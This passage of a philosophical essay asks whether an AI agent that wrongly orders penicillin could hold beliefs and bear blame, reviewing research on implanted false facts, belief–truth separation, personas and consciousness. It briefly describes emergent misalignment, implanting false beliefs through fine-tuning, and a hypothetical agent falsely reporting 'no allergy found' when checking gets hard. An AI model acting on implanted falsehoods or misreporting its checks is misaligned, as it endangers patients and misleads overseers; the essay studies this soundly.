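The smart oven task is the most like the penicillin order, because the false temperature ends up in code that would control a machine. Slocum and colleagues gave their models tools and realistic requirements for such tasks, and both the prompted and the fine-tuned models consistently used the implanted facts, except when the facts were absurd. Sutradhar and Roger also set tasks such as debugging code where the correct fix depended on the implanted fact. Their model often acted on the fact too, but it cited the prompt far more often than a model fine-tuned on that fact did. Together with Mendozza and Søgaard's steering results, this is good evidence that some belief-like states guide what models do as well as how they answer questions.

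The study by Slocum and colleagues is weaker evidence that a model's actions match its degree of confidence. It used a judge model to decide whether each response fitted the false fact or the true one, and left out ambiguous responses. A model could do well on this test even if its answers and its choices implied different credences. Engineers could look for such a mismatch by asking the hospital's agent how probable it is that the patient is allergic to penicillin, varying the risks of the two antibiotics, and recording when the agent switches drugs. If penicillin sends 10 in 100 allergic patients into shock, an agent with a credence of 0.91 in the allergy and no other reason to prefer either drug should switch as soon as the other antibiotic's risk falls below 9.1 in 100.

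This test matters most to interpretationists, since they need a single set of beliefs and desires that makes sense of both the agent's words and its orders. A representationalist can accept more disagreement between the words and the orders, as long as she can find the state that produced the order.

### What someone believes and what is true

Davidson held that a believer must have the concept of belief, which raises the question of whether models can distinguish what someone believes from what is true. In 2025, Suzgun and colleagues published KaBLE, a test of this ability. In one task, a user writes "I believe that X" and asks "Do I believe that X?" The correct answer is "yes" whether or not X is true, but models answered "no" more often when X was false.

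Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, repeated this task with ten models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3.5 families. They used 500 true and 500 false statements and 18 ways of expressing a belief. With "I believe", the models were on average 28 percentage points less accurate when the statement was false. The gap grew to 50 points with "I vaguely remember". With "I seriously doubt", the models were 14 points more accurate on false statements. This suggests that they were judging whether the statement was true, since they more readily agreed that a user doubted a statement when it was false.

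The models' written reasoning supported this. In about 43 per cent of a sample of that reasoning, the model mainly checked whether the statement was true. When it did this with a false statement, it answered correctly only 25 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent when it didn't. When Nguyen and Salim told the models not to check facts, accuracy on false statements rose from 48 to 81 per cent for "believe" and three similar expressions. It fell to 37 per cent when they required fact-checking instead. They conclude that the models can tell a user's belief from the truth but often answer the wrong question. They didn't test closed frontier models, which may behave differently.

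If a prompt says that Anna believes a cup is blue when it is really red, capable models answer "blue" about Anna's belief and "red" about the cup. In *Belief–Reality Separation Lives in Routing over a Shared Value Slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) traced this ability to two mechanisms. One holds the colour, and the other determines whether the question is about Anna's belief or the real cup. In Qwen2.5-14B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B, they swapped the part of the activations that held the colour between questions about belief and questions about reality. This moved the answer 87 to 95 per cent of the way to the swapped colour. The part that held the colour apparently didn't record whether the colour was real or only believed.

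This complicates the search for the hospital agent's beliefs. Suppose the doctor's message said "I'm certain she has no allergies", and engineers later found a state inside the agent that stood for "no allergy". That state might represent what the agent itself believed about the patient, or only the doctor's opinion. The engineers would also have to find out how the agent used the state when it placed the order. If the agent treated the doctor's opinion as a fact about the patient, it knew what the doctor believed but failed to distinguish that from what was true.

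## Whose beliefs would they be, and are they the system's own?

To say that a belief was the hospital agent's own, and not just a record of the doctor's opinion, we need to know what the agent is. Blame requires a single subject that had the belief, placed the order and can answer for it afterwards. A doctor is easy to pick out, because she has one body and one life. The hospital's agent runs on a model that takes part in thousands of other conversations at the same time, on machines in several cities. Even if we find the right subject, someone could object that its beliefs and goals aren't its own in the sense that blame requires, because its developers shaped them.

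### Weights, servers and conversations

Suppose the hospital had used two copies of the same model that evening. One processed the outside records and registered the allergy, but its summary went to a folder nobody opened. The other ordered the penicillin. If the model is the subject that holds beliefs, it believed the patient was allergic and ordered the drug anyway. If each copy is a separate subject, the one that ordered the penicillin did not know about the allergy.

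Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, approaches this problem with quasi-beliefs, which he ascribes on interpretationist grounds without claiming they are genuine beliefs. He accepts that models are too inconsistent in some areas to have quasi-beliefs there, but he thinks a consistent core remains. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, complains that Chalmers largely sidesteps the interesting problems by leaving out experience. Quasi-beliefs can't show that anyone deserves blame, but people who disagree about whether the agent has beliefs can still use them to work out which entity placed the order.

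*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reviews the candidates for what would hold an AI system's beliefs. The simplest is the model itself, meaning its architecture and trained weights. Chalmers rejects it because a model is an abstract object that doesn't change during a conversation and behaves very differently in different contexts. In the penicillin case, the weights didn't change when the agent processed the clinic's note, so they contain nothing about this patient.

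A physical instance is a particular piece of hardware running the model. Unlike the weights, it exists in one place and changes over time, but it rarely corresponds to one conversation. A provider may send each step of a job to a server in a different state, and each server may be handling many other conversations. If the subject were a server, one subject might have processed the note and another placed the order, while both also did unrelated work for other users.

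For this reason, many philosophers favor the virtual instance, the model as it runs in a single conversation, on whatever hardware. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* reports that Chalmers compares it to the shopping cart on Amazon's website, which also depends on machines around the world. Such virtual entities are no less real than ordinary ones. But a provider may switch models partway through a conversation, for example by sending harder steps to a model trained to reason at length, and there would then be two virtual instances. Chalmers therefore prefers the thread, a series of virtual instances in which each takes over the conversation from the one before. If a small model had processed the note and a larger one had placed the order, the thread would have done both.

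Jonathan Birch rejects all these candidates as lasting subjects. He argues that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights link one step of a conversation to the next, and that this is much less than the memories and character that connect a person's past and present. He calls the apparent conversation partner a "persisting interlocutor illusion". If he is right, no single subject lasted long enough to register the allergy, order the drug and explain itself to the family.

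Beckmann and Butlin reply that Birch overlooks how attention works. For each token, every attention head computes a key, which indicates what kind of information is there, and a value, which contains the information. The system stores both. At a later token, the head computes a query, compares it with the stored keys and retrieves the values that match best. In Llama 3 70B, the calculation at the 101st token can draw on

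8 heads × 80 layers × 100 earlier tokens = 64,000 links

each of which carries 128 numbers. Beckmann and Butlin think these links connect the steps of a conversation in something like the way mental states do. Since a different model would have to start again from the transcript, they favour the virtual instance over the thread.

Birch could answer that the links add nothing to what he already counted, because anyone with the weights and the transcript can recompute the same keys and values. Recomputing them also lets the hospital, if it keeps the transcript, resume the conversation a month later and ask why the agent ordered penicillin. If it opens a new conversation instead, the reply comes from a virtual instance that never placed the order. We can't tell from the word "I" in the reply which entity is answering. According to *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025), models and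 their users can legitimately use "I" sometimes for something within a conversation and sometimes for something beyond it.

### Characters and worldviews

The beliefs might instead belong to the character that the model plays. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, treats talk with chatbots as a kind of make-believe, and nobody blames an actor for a murder in a play. But unlike a character in a novel, a chatbot can send an order to a real pharmacy. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* makes a similar point about Frodo, the hero of *The Lord of the Rings*, who affects us only through Tolkien's story, whereas a language model responds to what we say.

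Beckmann and Butlin take these characters, or personas, seriously because researchers can now find what underlies them. A model fine-tuned to write insecure code may also become malicious in conversations unrelated to programming, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Researchers have also found persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits. Beckmann and Butlin therefore propose two further candidates, a persona within one conversation and a persona that belongs to the model more generally, and they think neither is easy to dismiss.

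Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, tested how far a model's expressed beliefs depend on its persona. They gave eight models two questionnaires based on the psychology of human worldviews. One has 18 items about whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive. The other has 42 questions on subjects such as human nature, authority and the purpose of life. They then repeated the questionnaires after telling each model, in a single sentence, that it was an AI agent, a philosopher, a tax accountant or a tax accountant who helps clients evade taxes. (Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined the last of these roles.)

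The roles barely changed the answers to the first questionnaire, although the tax evader rated the world as somewhat less good and less safe. They had more effect on the second, where the philosopher moved towards a spiritual view of reality and both accountants moved towards a human-centred view of nature. The tax evader changed the most positions, notably on moral and social questions. A 171-word prompt about mindfulness and boundless care, which described a way of seeing the world instead of a role, changed more than half of the positions in the second questionnaire.

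Lopez-Sola and colleagues suggest that a persona is only one layer of a model's beliefs, with a broader worldview behind it. Answers to the first questionnaire support this, since they mostly stayed the same across personas. Answers to the second are harder to interpret, because a model told to be a tax evader may only be playing a part. The researchers asked each question separately, so the results don't show whether a persona keeps its beliefs through a long conversation.

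General beliefs and beliefs about a particular patient may therefore belong to different entities. A view that the world is dangerous might belong to a model or to one of its lasting personas. A belief about the patient's allergy can belong only to something that had access to the clinic's note, and the best candidate is the virtual instance that processed the note and placed the order. But a tendency to skip old records would show up in many conversations, so if we wanted to criticise it as we criticise a doctor's carelessness, we would have to criticise the persona or the model.

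### Making a mechanism one's own

Fischer and Ravizza's account of control in *Responsibility and Control* (1998) requires the mechanism behind an action, such as deliberation or habit, to be moderately responsive to reasons and also to be the person's own.

Moderate responsiveness has two parts. The mechanism must be regularly receptive to reasons, meaning it would recognise a range of reasons, including moral ones, in a pattern that others can understand. If the hospital's agent would treat a risk of a rash as a reason to avoid penicillin, it should treat a risk of death as a stronger one. The mechanism must also be at least weakly reactive, meaning that in some possible situation it would recognise a sufficient reason to act differently and would act differently for that reason. Fischer and Ravizza set this requirement low because people are often to blame when they see what they ought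 to do and fail to do it.

Engineers could test for both parts by changing the patient's file. They could make the reaction described in the note milder or more severe, remove the alternative drug, or add a reason that should not matter, such as the doctor's wish to finish early. If the agent's orders changed with the strength of the medical reasons, that would be good evidence of receptivity. One order that changed for the right reason would be enough for reactivity.

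These tests are informative only if the same mechanism operates each time. Fleig-Goldstein (2026) points out in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* that we don't know how to identify the mechanisms behind an AI system's actions. Suppose the agent usually weighs the patient's risks, but this time it placed the order just because the note contained the word "penicillin". The agent would pass the tests even though the mechanism behind this order wasn't responsive to reasons. Engineers would have to trace the computation that produced this order as well as test how the agent behaves in other cases.

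A mechanism becomes someone's own, according to Fischer and Ravizza, when she takes responsibility for it. Children usually do this as they grow up and adults praise and blame them. It has three conditions:

- She sees herself as an agent whose choices have effects in the world.
- She accepts that others may fairly praise or blame her for how she acts.
- She bases this view of herself on evidence in an appropriate way.

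A model could give some evidence of meeting the first condition by distinguishing its own chart entries from those of other staff and correctly predicting what would have happened if it had ordered another drug. The second condition is harder to test, because developers can train a model to say that it accepts blame or that it doesn't. It would be stronger evidence if the model reported its own mistakes before anyone found them and took more care afterwards.

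Fischer and Ravizza include the third condition partly to exclude people whose view of themselves was implanted. Developers can implant beliefs in language models, as Slocum and colleagues did with false facts. If developers trained a model on thousands of documents stating that it was a fair target of blame, it might believe this firmly and still fail the third condition. To meet the condition, the model would have to base that view on the effects of its actions and others' responses to them.

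Another problem is that the virtual instance placed the order, but the training that shaped how it chooses happened to the weights. The instance existed only from the start of the job, so it had little time to take responsibility for anything. A defender of machine responsibility could say that each instance inherits the model's history, as an adult inherits her childhood. But an adult is the same person as the child, whereas thousands of instances begin from the same weights and have no memory of one another.

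### Beliefs that designers chose

Courtenage (2023) argues in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility* that a machine's history rules out responsibility. He distinguishes limits on what someone can do from interference with how they choose. Suppose X secretly makes sure that Y can only do things that harm Z. Y may still be responsible if he harms Z because he wants to. But if X secretly gives Y the beliefs and desires that lead him to harm Z, Y isn't responsible, even though he does what he wants. Robert Kane calls this kind of interference covert nonconstraining control.

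Courtenage thinks design has the same effect on a machine. People build machines to achieve their own goals, and they can rely on a machine only if its design settles what it will seek and how it will choose. He concludes that machines are permanently excused, though he thinks companies are not, because their members have wills of their own. An excuse that always applies works like an exemption, so on his view no belief about the patient could make the hospital's agent blameworthy.

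He considers the reply that a machine can act unpredictably or rewrite its own program. He thinks randomness doesn't help, because the designers also chose to have the machine use it. A person who rolls a die to choose between two harmful acts is responsible because she chose to roll it. Rewriting the program doesn't help either, because the machine would evaluate it by standards that came from the original design.

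But people also begin with standards they didn't choose. When an adult reconsiders her upbringing, she uses habits of thought that her parents and teachers helped to form. If this regress excuses every machine, it seems to excuse every person too. Courtenage partly accepts the comparison. He cites Michael Garnett's view that people can be free enough to be responsible as long as the influence of others stays below some threshold. Courtenage doesn't say where the threshold lies, but he allows that a machine with a sufficiently general design might be responsible too. His example is a robot that has the broad goal of making people happy and must learn for itself how to do it.

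Language models don't obviously fall on the wrong side of that line. Courtenage's examples include a facial recognition program that can't add a new category or refuse to classify. Nobody chose the hospital agent's beliefs one by one. It learned about penicillin from text by many authors, and whatever it believed about the patient came from her records. Emergent misalignment also shows that developers can give a model traits they never intended. X wanted Z to suffer, but the developers presumably wanted the agent to prescribe safely.

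None of this shows that the agent was free. A brain tumour can change someone's desires without anyone intending it, and we may still excuse what he does. Derk Pereboom raises the general problem with four cases. In the first, neuroscientists control a man's reasoning from moment to moment so that he commits a murder for selfish reasons. In the second, they programmed him at the beginning of his life. In the third, his community strictly trained him to reason selfishly. In the fourth, he is an ordinary person in a world where earlier causes determine everything. In every case he acts on his own desires and can respond to reasons. Pereboom finds no difference between one case and the next that could affect responsibility, and concludes that the man isn't responsible in any of them.

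The hospital's agent most resembles the man whom neuroscientists programmed at the beginning of his life. Someone who accepts Pereboom's conclusion will excuse both the agent and human doctors. Someone who thinks people are still responsible after a strict upbringing has to explain how programming is different. Fischer and Ravizza can point to the way a person takes responsibility for her own decision process, and Dennett to the difference between education and brainwashing. On either answer, Courtenage's argument excuses only machines whose design leaves them unable to respond to reasons or to make their decision process their own, not every machine that someone designed.

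### Sampling and choosing

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, objects to how language models work more than to where their goals came from. He argues that moral responsibility requires an agent who can commit itself to a course of action. Such an agent needs two things:

- Intrinsic intentionality: its states are about something for the agent itself, and not only for those who interpret them. A thermometer that shows 22°C is about the temperature only because people read it that way.
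- Self-attributed action: it can treat what it does as its own, and endorse it or disown it.

In Keshet's view, language models have neither, because they only sample each token from a set of probabilities. Suppose the agent gives "penicillin" a probability of 0.6 and "doxycycline", an antibiotic that isn't related to penicillin, 0.4. Under greedy decoding, the software always takes the most probable token, so it writes "penicillin" every time. It can also apply a setting called temperature, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results. With T at 0.5, the probability of "penicillin" is

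0.6² / (0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.36 / 0.52 ≈ 0.69

An engineer can therefore change how often the patient gets penicillin without changing anything the model computed about her. Keshet is right that a random draw of this kind isn't a choice. The outcome would vary from run to run, but that wouldn't make the agent the author of the order.

Even if the random draw of a word isn't a choice, something else in the system might be. If processing the note raises the probability of "doxycycline" from 0.1 to 0.999, the calculation before the draw almost entirely determines the word. Human decisions may also involve some random activity in the brain. Keshet's argument therefore depends on his claim that the calculation involves no recognition of reasons. He supports it with the familiar objections about statistical patterns and missing grounding, which are hard to reconcile with the way Othello-GPT used its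 representation of the board. He extends the claim to reasoning models, which he says select among possible answers by likelihood, consistency or an external score.

Functionalists would object that a mental state is whatever plays the right causal role, so a system with the right organisation has beliefs and commitments regardless of what it is made of. Keshet answers that functional equivalence in inputs and outputs doesn't make a system's states meaningful to the system itself. But most functionalists also care about how the internal states interact. If one of the agent's states tracked the allergy, changed with the evidence and controlled its orders, Keshet would have to say what else the state needs to be about the allergy for the agent. He says intrinsic intentionality may have a physical basis, but he gives no test for it.

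Compatibilists hold that a free action can have ordinary causes, as long as those causes include a mechanism that responds to reasons. Keshet accepts this and denies only that language models have such mechanisms, so his disagreement with compatibilists is partly empirical. If the tests with altered files showed that an agent's orders followed the strength of the medical reasons, that would be evidence against his claim that statistical patterns govern its behaviour instead of reasons.

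Keshet also observes that a model may say that people ought to keep their promises and later justify breaking one, without being able to reconcile the two statements. If both statements occur in one conversation, this is good evidence against commitment. If they occur in separate conversations, it is good evidence only if the same subject spoke both times. Two virtual instances might disagree without either being inconsistent, as two doctors might.

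### Answering for a belief

We hold people to account for some beliefs even if they never act on them. A doctor who believes that women exaggerate their pain owes an explanation for this belief, and "I didn't choose to believe it" would be a poor one. Yet the argument behind that excuse looks strong. Ma and Valton (2023), in *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief*, set it out in this way:

1. People are morally responsible for a belief only if they can voluntarily choose whether to have it.
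2. They can't voluntarily choose what to believe.
3. So they aren't morally responsible for their beliefs.

In *Responsibility for Believing* (2008), Pamela Hieronymi argues that people are answerable for their beliefs, whether or not they decided to have them, because those beliefs are part of their view of the world. On her account, to believe something is to have settled for oneself whether it is true, so we can ask believers for the reasons they take to settle that question. They control their beliefs by reconsidering the question, which differs from raising an arm at will.

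On this account, the hospital's agent would be answerable for believing that the patient had no allergy only if it had settled that question for itself, for example by searching the records for allergies and finding none listed. If the software had filled in "none" automatically and the agent had merely passed the entry on, the agent would have nothing to defend.

Ma and Valton think AI systems might eventually be more responsible for their beliefs than people are. They suggest a machine could have more voluntary control because it could delete information from its memory, which people can't do at will. But someone who took a pill to forget a patient's allergy wouldn't have settled whether the patient was allergic. He would have interfered with his own mind, and we would blame him for taking the pill. An agent that deleted the clinic's note would be in the same position. Deletion gives it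 control over which beliefs it has, but not the kind of control that Hieronymi thinks makes believers answerable.

They also argue that machines have larger memories and process information faster, so they have less excuse for relying on stereotypes and other shortcuts. This seems right for some tasks, but models have their own limits. Fleig-Goldstein mentions the finding that models struggle to use information from the middle of a long input, where a two-year-old note might be.

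Ma and Valton propose a wider "ethics of AI belief", which would study what AI systems ought to believe and whether moral and practical considerations bear on this as well as evidence. They are willing to speak of belief-like states instead of beliefs. They also discuss whether a belief can wrong someone by itself, using the example of COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. It gave a risk score of 8 to Brisha Borden, a Black woman whose record consisted of four juvenile misdemeanours, and a score of 3 to Vernon Prater, a white man with two armed robberies and one attempted armed robbery on his record. Ma and Valton disagree with each other about whether Borden's score would have wronged her if nobody had seen it or acted on it.

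Ma and Valton also discuss whether higher stakes demand stronger evidence. They think a program should need more evidence to conclude that a patient has cancer than that she has flu. By the same reasoning, one search that returned nothing might justify the hospital's agent in believing that a patient had no preference about her meals, but not that she had no drug allergies. This is a standard for which beliefs a system ought to form, and it doesn't make the system responsible for failing to meet it. Ma and Valton hold that, for now, the people who design and deploy AI systems are generally responsible.

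### Commitment to a norm

Keshet requires commitment but doesn't say how to detect it. Fleig-Goldstein, who also makes accountability depend on commitment to norms, proposes a way. He thinks that for the foreseeable future we won't be able to tell what AI systems believe by examining their internals, so he looks for a capacity that shows up in behaviour, which he calls meta-reflection. A system has this capacity with respect to a goal if, when its limitations change, it changes its strategy so that it still does as well as the new limitations allow.

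His examples include people committed to avoiding animal products. One gives up when nothing else is on the menu, another only when starving on a desert island, and a third never does. We learn how strong a commitment is by making the goal harder to achieve and seeing when the person stops pursuing it. One system is more strongly committed than another if every condition that defeats the first also defeats the second, and some further condition defeats only the second. Many commitments can't be compared this way, such as those of a person who eats meat only when hungry and another who eats it only to be polite.

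Fleig-Goldstein thinks that language models already have real but limited commitments. GPT-3 would often agree that 3 + 3 is 7 if a user insisted, whereas GPT-4 held to the right answer, which he takes as a sign of commitment to norms of rationality. By contrast, some image generators drew an elephant when asked for a room without one, apologised when the user complained, and then drew another, so their apologies are poor evidence of commitment.

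To test the hospital's agent, engineers could disable its search tool, bury the note in a longer file, or add a message from a doctor wrongly saying that someone had already checked for allergies. A committed agent would look for another way to find out, perhaps by asking the nurse, and would return to the search tool once it worked again. An agent that wrote "no allergy found" as soon as checking became difficult would be very weakly committed at best.

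This test is better than asking the agent whether it cares about allergies, but it may be too easy to pass. Fleig-Goldstein accepts that a system can be committed to winning at chess, and a program that adjusted its search well whenever it had less time or memory might qualify, yet we wouldn't resent it for losing. He requires commitment to the norms of the relevant domain, so a chess program wouldn't be accountable for breaches of medical ethics. But Akeel Bilgrami, whom he quotes on commitment, says that a committed person must be prepared to criticise herself or accept criticism when she falls short. Pursuing a goal persistently doesn't obviously include this. Keshet would add that the goal still might not matter to the system itself.

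Fleig-Goldstein also distinguishes three kinds of failure in a committed agent. An excusable failure comes from a limitation the agent can't reasonably overcome, such as an imperfect memory. A forgivable one comes from a limitation it could reasonably overcome, and the agent is to blame. The third kind shows that the agent can't improve enough to count as competent, so it isn't accountable. A driver who misses a speed limit sign while avoiding a dangerous car has an excuse, one who misses it because he is upset about work deserves a ticket, and one who repeatedly drives drunk should lose his licence.

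These categories are hard to apply to a model with fixed weights. It can't train itself out of any weakness, and that fact could either excuse it or show that it was never competent. It may be more useful to ask whether the agent could have worked around the weakness during the job. If it tends to miss notes in the middle of long files but can search again for the word "allergy", and does so when someone points out the problem, its failure to run that search on this patient's file looks forgivable, and so blameworthy. If it keeps missing such notes after repeated correction, Fleig-Goldstein's account gives us reason to stop treating it as a competent prescriber, but no reason to blame it.

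## Does responsible belief require consciousness or moral understanding?

Suppose the hospital's agent had beliefs of its own, and it ordered penicillin for the patient even though it believed that she was allergic and that the drug might kill her. We would blame a doctor who did this. Some philosophers would still exempt the agent from blame because it lacks phenomenal consciousness, or the capacity to have experiences. They argue that a being without experiences can't understand why harming someone is wrong. The agent might also fail to grasp that it was the one placing the order.

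If moral agency requires consciousness, the hospital's agent is probably exempt, because few experts think that current systems are conscious. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, about 3 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that AI systems of the time were conscious, while 82 per cent rejected it or leaned against it. In a later survey, AI researchers gave a median credence of 1 per cent that systems with subjective experience existed in 2024, rising to 25 per cent for 2034 and 70 per cent for 2100.

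### Why moral agency might require consciousness

The philosopher Kenneth Einar Himma starts from two capacities that are generally thought to be necessary for moral agency and, together, sufficient for it. A moral agent can freely choose what it does, unlike someone whom a drug has made uncontrollably angry. It also knows right from wrong, which requires four abilities:

- It understands moral concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible".
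- It grasps basic principles, such as that it is wrong to harm people intentionally without justification.
- It can pick out the facts that make a principle relevant, such as a patient's allergy.
- It can apply the principle correctly in clear cases.

Himma thinks both capacities presuppose consciousness, although these descriptions don't mention it. He adds that it is irrational to praise or censure something that can't feel pride or shame, however sophisticated its computations.

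The hospital's agent can at least appear to have all four abilities, so we need a reason to think this appearance is misleading. The point about pride and shame concerns the purpose of praise and blame, so it doesn't give us one. It could be true even if an unconscious system knew that its order was wrong.

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, does offer a reason. Philosophers use the word "zombie" for an imaginary being that is physically identical to a person and behaves in the same way, but has no experiences. A moral zombie would give to charity and protect the vulnerable, or betray and injure people, without ever feeling empathy or guilt. It could cause great good or harm, but so can a hurricane. Véliz argues that it couldn't be a moral agent, and that algorithms are in the same position:

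1. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons.
2. To act for moral reasons, it must value something and understand why it matters.
3. Only a being that can feel pleasure and pain can do this.
4. Algorithms feel nothing.
5. So algorithms are not moral agents.

Most of the disagreement is about the third step. Véliz imagines a woman who asks a moral zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts. The zombie moves, but it has never felt pain, so Véliz doubts it is responding to the woman's reason. In her view, when people consider an action, they imagine the pleasure or pain it might cause, and this moves them to act or refrain. They must have felt some pain themselves, but not every kind, since someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour. Véliz allows that a system without feelings could have a list of "values" with numerical weights, but she thinks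 nothing on the list would matter to the system.

Some of Véliz's supporting claims fit language models less well than they fit earlier programs. She says that people can't persuade an algorithm with good reasons and can only reprogram it. But a doctor might now get the hospital's agent to change an order by explaining why the order is dangerous, without reprogramming the agent. Véliz also argues that algorithms can only follow crude substitutes for moral reasons, such as a rule against making people cry. That rule would forbid vaccinating children, and no programmer could foresee every exception. But language models don't depend on a programmer's list of exceptions. These changes don't refute her central claim, because a system could respond flexibly to everything a doctor wrote and still not care what happened to the patient.

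### The case for moral agents without experiences

In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) imagines a team that builds a robot with every capacity they can give it except phenomenal consciousness. She argues that such a robot could act for moral reasons and be a moral agent.

The robot would still need what Ned Block called access consciousness. A state is access-conscious if its content is available to other processes, such as memory and reasoning. The hospital agent's information about the patient's allergy would be access-conscious if the agent could use it to answer questions, reason about related drugs and choose what to order. If the clinic's note affected only a summary for the ward, the agent would not meet even this requirement.

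Semler considers four capacities that moral agency seems to require, and argues that a being could have each of them without experiences.

On the standard account, action requires beliefs, desires and intentions. A belief can guide action without being felt. Someone who believes that Switzerland is a country may take her passport to Zurich because of it, but there is nothing it feels like to believe it. Semler says that the most popular theories of belief don't require consciousness. Schwitzgebel's full account is an exception. Desires seem more likely to require consciousness, because wanting something often involves a feeling. But someone may want a marker so that she can write on a whiteboard, and want to write on it so that she can share what she knows, without feeling anything in particular. Semler favours the view that a desire is a state that combines with beliefs to produce action.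 Intentions mostly involve planning, which doesn't require a feeling either.

A moral agent must also have moral concepts, which Semler takes to mean using them accurately and in sophisticated ways. This includes being able to recombine concepts, so someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute and dogs are scary. A moral agent should also be able to tell moral rules from conventions. The hardest case is the concept of pain, since a being without consciousness wouldn't know what pain feels like. But we use a third-person concept when we think about other people's pain. A being with only this concept could know that people want to avoid pain, that causing pain is bad, and how pain affects what people do. Semler thinks this is enough for the being to know its obligations.

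The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno objects that nobody can fully grasp the concept "wrong" without moral emotions. He compares someone who lacks them to a blind woman who identifies colours with a light-measuring device. She can draw many of the conclusions sighted people draw, but he thinks she can't grasp why some colours calm people and others don't. Semler replies that the woman could learn that blue is calming, and even the neural explanation. It would also be implausible to say she has no concept of colour just because she finds some conclusions harder to reach.

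The third capacity, responsiveness to moral reasons, has three parts. Suppose Aleks can take a quick route home that would injure a bystander or a slower one that would injure nobody. He must notice the danger to the bystander, count it as a reason against the quick route and be able to change his plans because of it. People often notice such things through their feelings, but they can also learn from a description that someone is in pain. Semler adds that fear and self-interest often distort moral judgement, so someone can feel the force of a reason and still respond to it badly.

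The last capacity is moral understanding, or grasping why an action is wrong. Semler thinks this consists largely of abilities to reason and explain, which don't depend on experience.

She also answers the objection that an unconscious being would have no motive to act morally. Most philosophers accept that people sometimes do what is right for its own sake, whatever they expect to feel afterwards. An unconscious being could likewise want others to be well. It might even have fewer selfish desires than we do, because it would get no pleasure from satisfying them.

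### Understanding pain without feeling it

Semler's argument is weakest on moral understanding. Her opponents say that a moral agent needs a "kernel" of experience, meaning at least some acquaintance with pleasure and pain. She replies with examples of people who understand things they haven't experienced. Someone who has never been a refugee can know that being one matters morally, and we know that it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, although we can't imagine what its suffering is like. She also gives the example of Mel, who has often been sad but would be wrong to think that this alone lets her understand depression.

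The people in these examples are all conscious, so the examples show only that moral understanding doesn't require the same experience as the victim's. It may still require some experience. Semler accepts this and calls her claim partly speculative, since no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness. She argues that her opponents must explain why knowing that pain is bad isn't enough, and why having felt pain would help anyone understand morality more broadly.

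They could answer the first question by pointing to where the knowledge comes from. Someone who has burned her hand doesn't need to be told that pain is bad. A language model without experiences has only learned that people describe pain as bad and try to avoid it. If its training text had consistently described pain as pleasant, the model would presumably represent it that way, and would have no experience of its own to correct the mistake.

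This is a real difference, but it concerns the grounds for a belief, and blame doesn't seem to require first-hand grounds. A doctor who has never had an allergic reaction relies on patients' accounts and textbooks. If she ignores a documented allergy, she can't excuse herself by saying she has never had a reaction.

The penicillin case also differs from the example of the woman's foot, because the worst danger is death, which no doctor has experienced. A doctor understands that killing the patient would be wrong because the patient wants to live, has plans and has a family who would lose her. An unconscious system could believe all of this. Véliz could reply that people dread such harms in a way that a being without feelings can't, as she says about extreme poverty. But dread makes the facts about the patient matter to the doctor without adding any new ones.

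The dispute is therefore more about concern than knowledge. If the agent knew that the patient might die and didn't care, its indifference wouldn't normally be an excuse, and on quality-of-will views it would be a reason for blame. But something can be blamed for indifference only if it is capable of concern. If concern for a patient is a stable desire that she be well, and a desire is whatever plays the right role in producing action, then an unconscious system could have it. If concern must be felt, an unconscious system couldn't have it, however much it knew. Semler gives good reasons to think that many ordinary desires involve no feeling. These reasons are less convincing about concern for others, because Thea, who wants a marker, can also feel disappointed without it.

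### Right answers and moral understanding

A person could give the right answer to every moral question by looking it up in a rulebook, without understanding any of the answers. To say what understanding adds, Semler uses a list of abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills. Take the claim that it was wrong to order penicillin for this patient, and the explanation that the order put her life at risk for no good reason. Someone who understands why the order was wrong can:

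- follow the explanation when someone else gives it
- give it in her own words
- conclude from the explanation that the order was wrong
- draw the corresponding conclusion in a similar case, such as an order for a blood-thinning drug when a patient is bleeding
- supply the explanation after learning only that the order was wrong
- do the same in the similar case.

The hospital's agent could probably produce suitable sentences for all six. But it may have learned the explanations the same way it learned the answers, since many texts on medical ethics contain both. It is hard to tell whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. Haas and colleagues, whose plan for testing moral competence Freire and colleagues describe, call this the facsimile problem.

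Testers could use the two abilities that involve similar cases to investigate this, by writing a case that looks like a familiar one but has a different answer. Suppose a patient's records list a penicillin allergy, but a specialist has since ruled it out, and penicillin is by far the best treatment for her infection. An agent that had only learned to object whenever "allergy" and "penicillin" occur together would refuse to order the drug, while one that understood why such orders are usually wrong would see that the reason no longer applied. Testers would need many such cases, because the agent could get one right by luck or have met something like it in training.

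Haas and colleagues identify two further problems. First, moral judgements depend on many considerations, and a competent judge must also ignore irrelevant ones. Second, models can answer from several incompatible moral viewpoints. If the agent condemned the order when a nurse asked about it and defended it when a manager did, we would have no stable judgement to ascribe to it. Freire and colleagues consider this the most serious of the three problems. They also cite findings that models can fail to notice violations of human values, and that the values models express can change with the wording of the prompt.

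Even a model that passed all these tests might not be a moral agent. Freire and colleagues distinguish moral competence, the ability to identify and weigh moral considerations, from moral agency. An AI agent might judge every test case correctly and still place dangerous orders.

The ability to explain may also be the wrong test of moral understanding. Paulina Sliwa argues that moral understanding is simply knowing right from wrong, and that people often know an action is wrong without being able to say why. A nurse who refuses to give a drug because something about the order seems wrong may understand more than an agent that fluently explains the danger but orders the drug anyway.

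### The comparison with psychopaths

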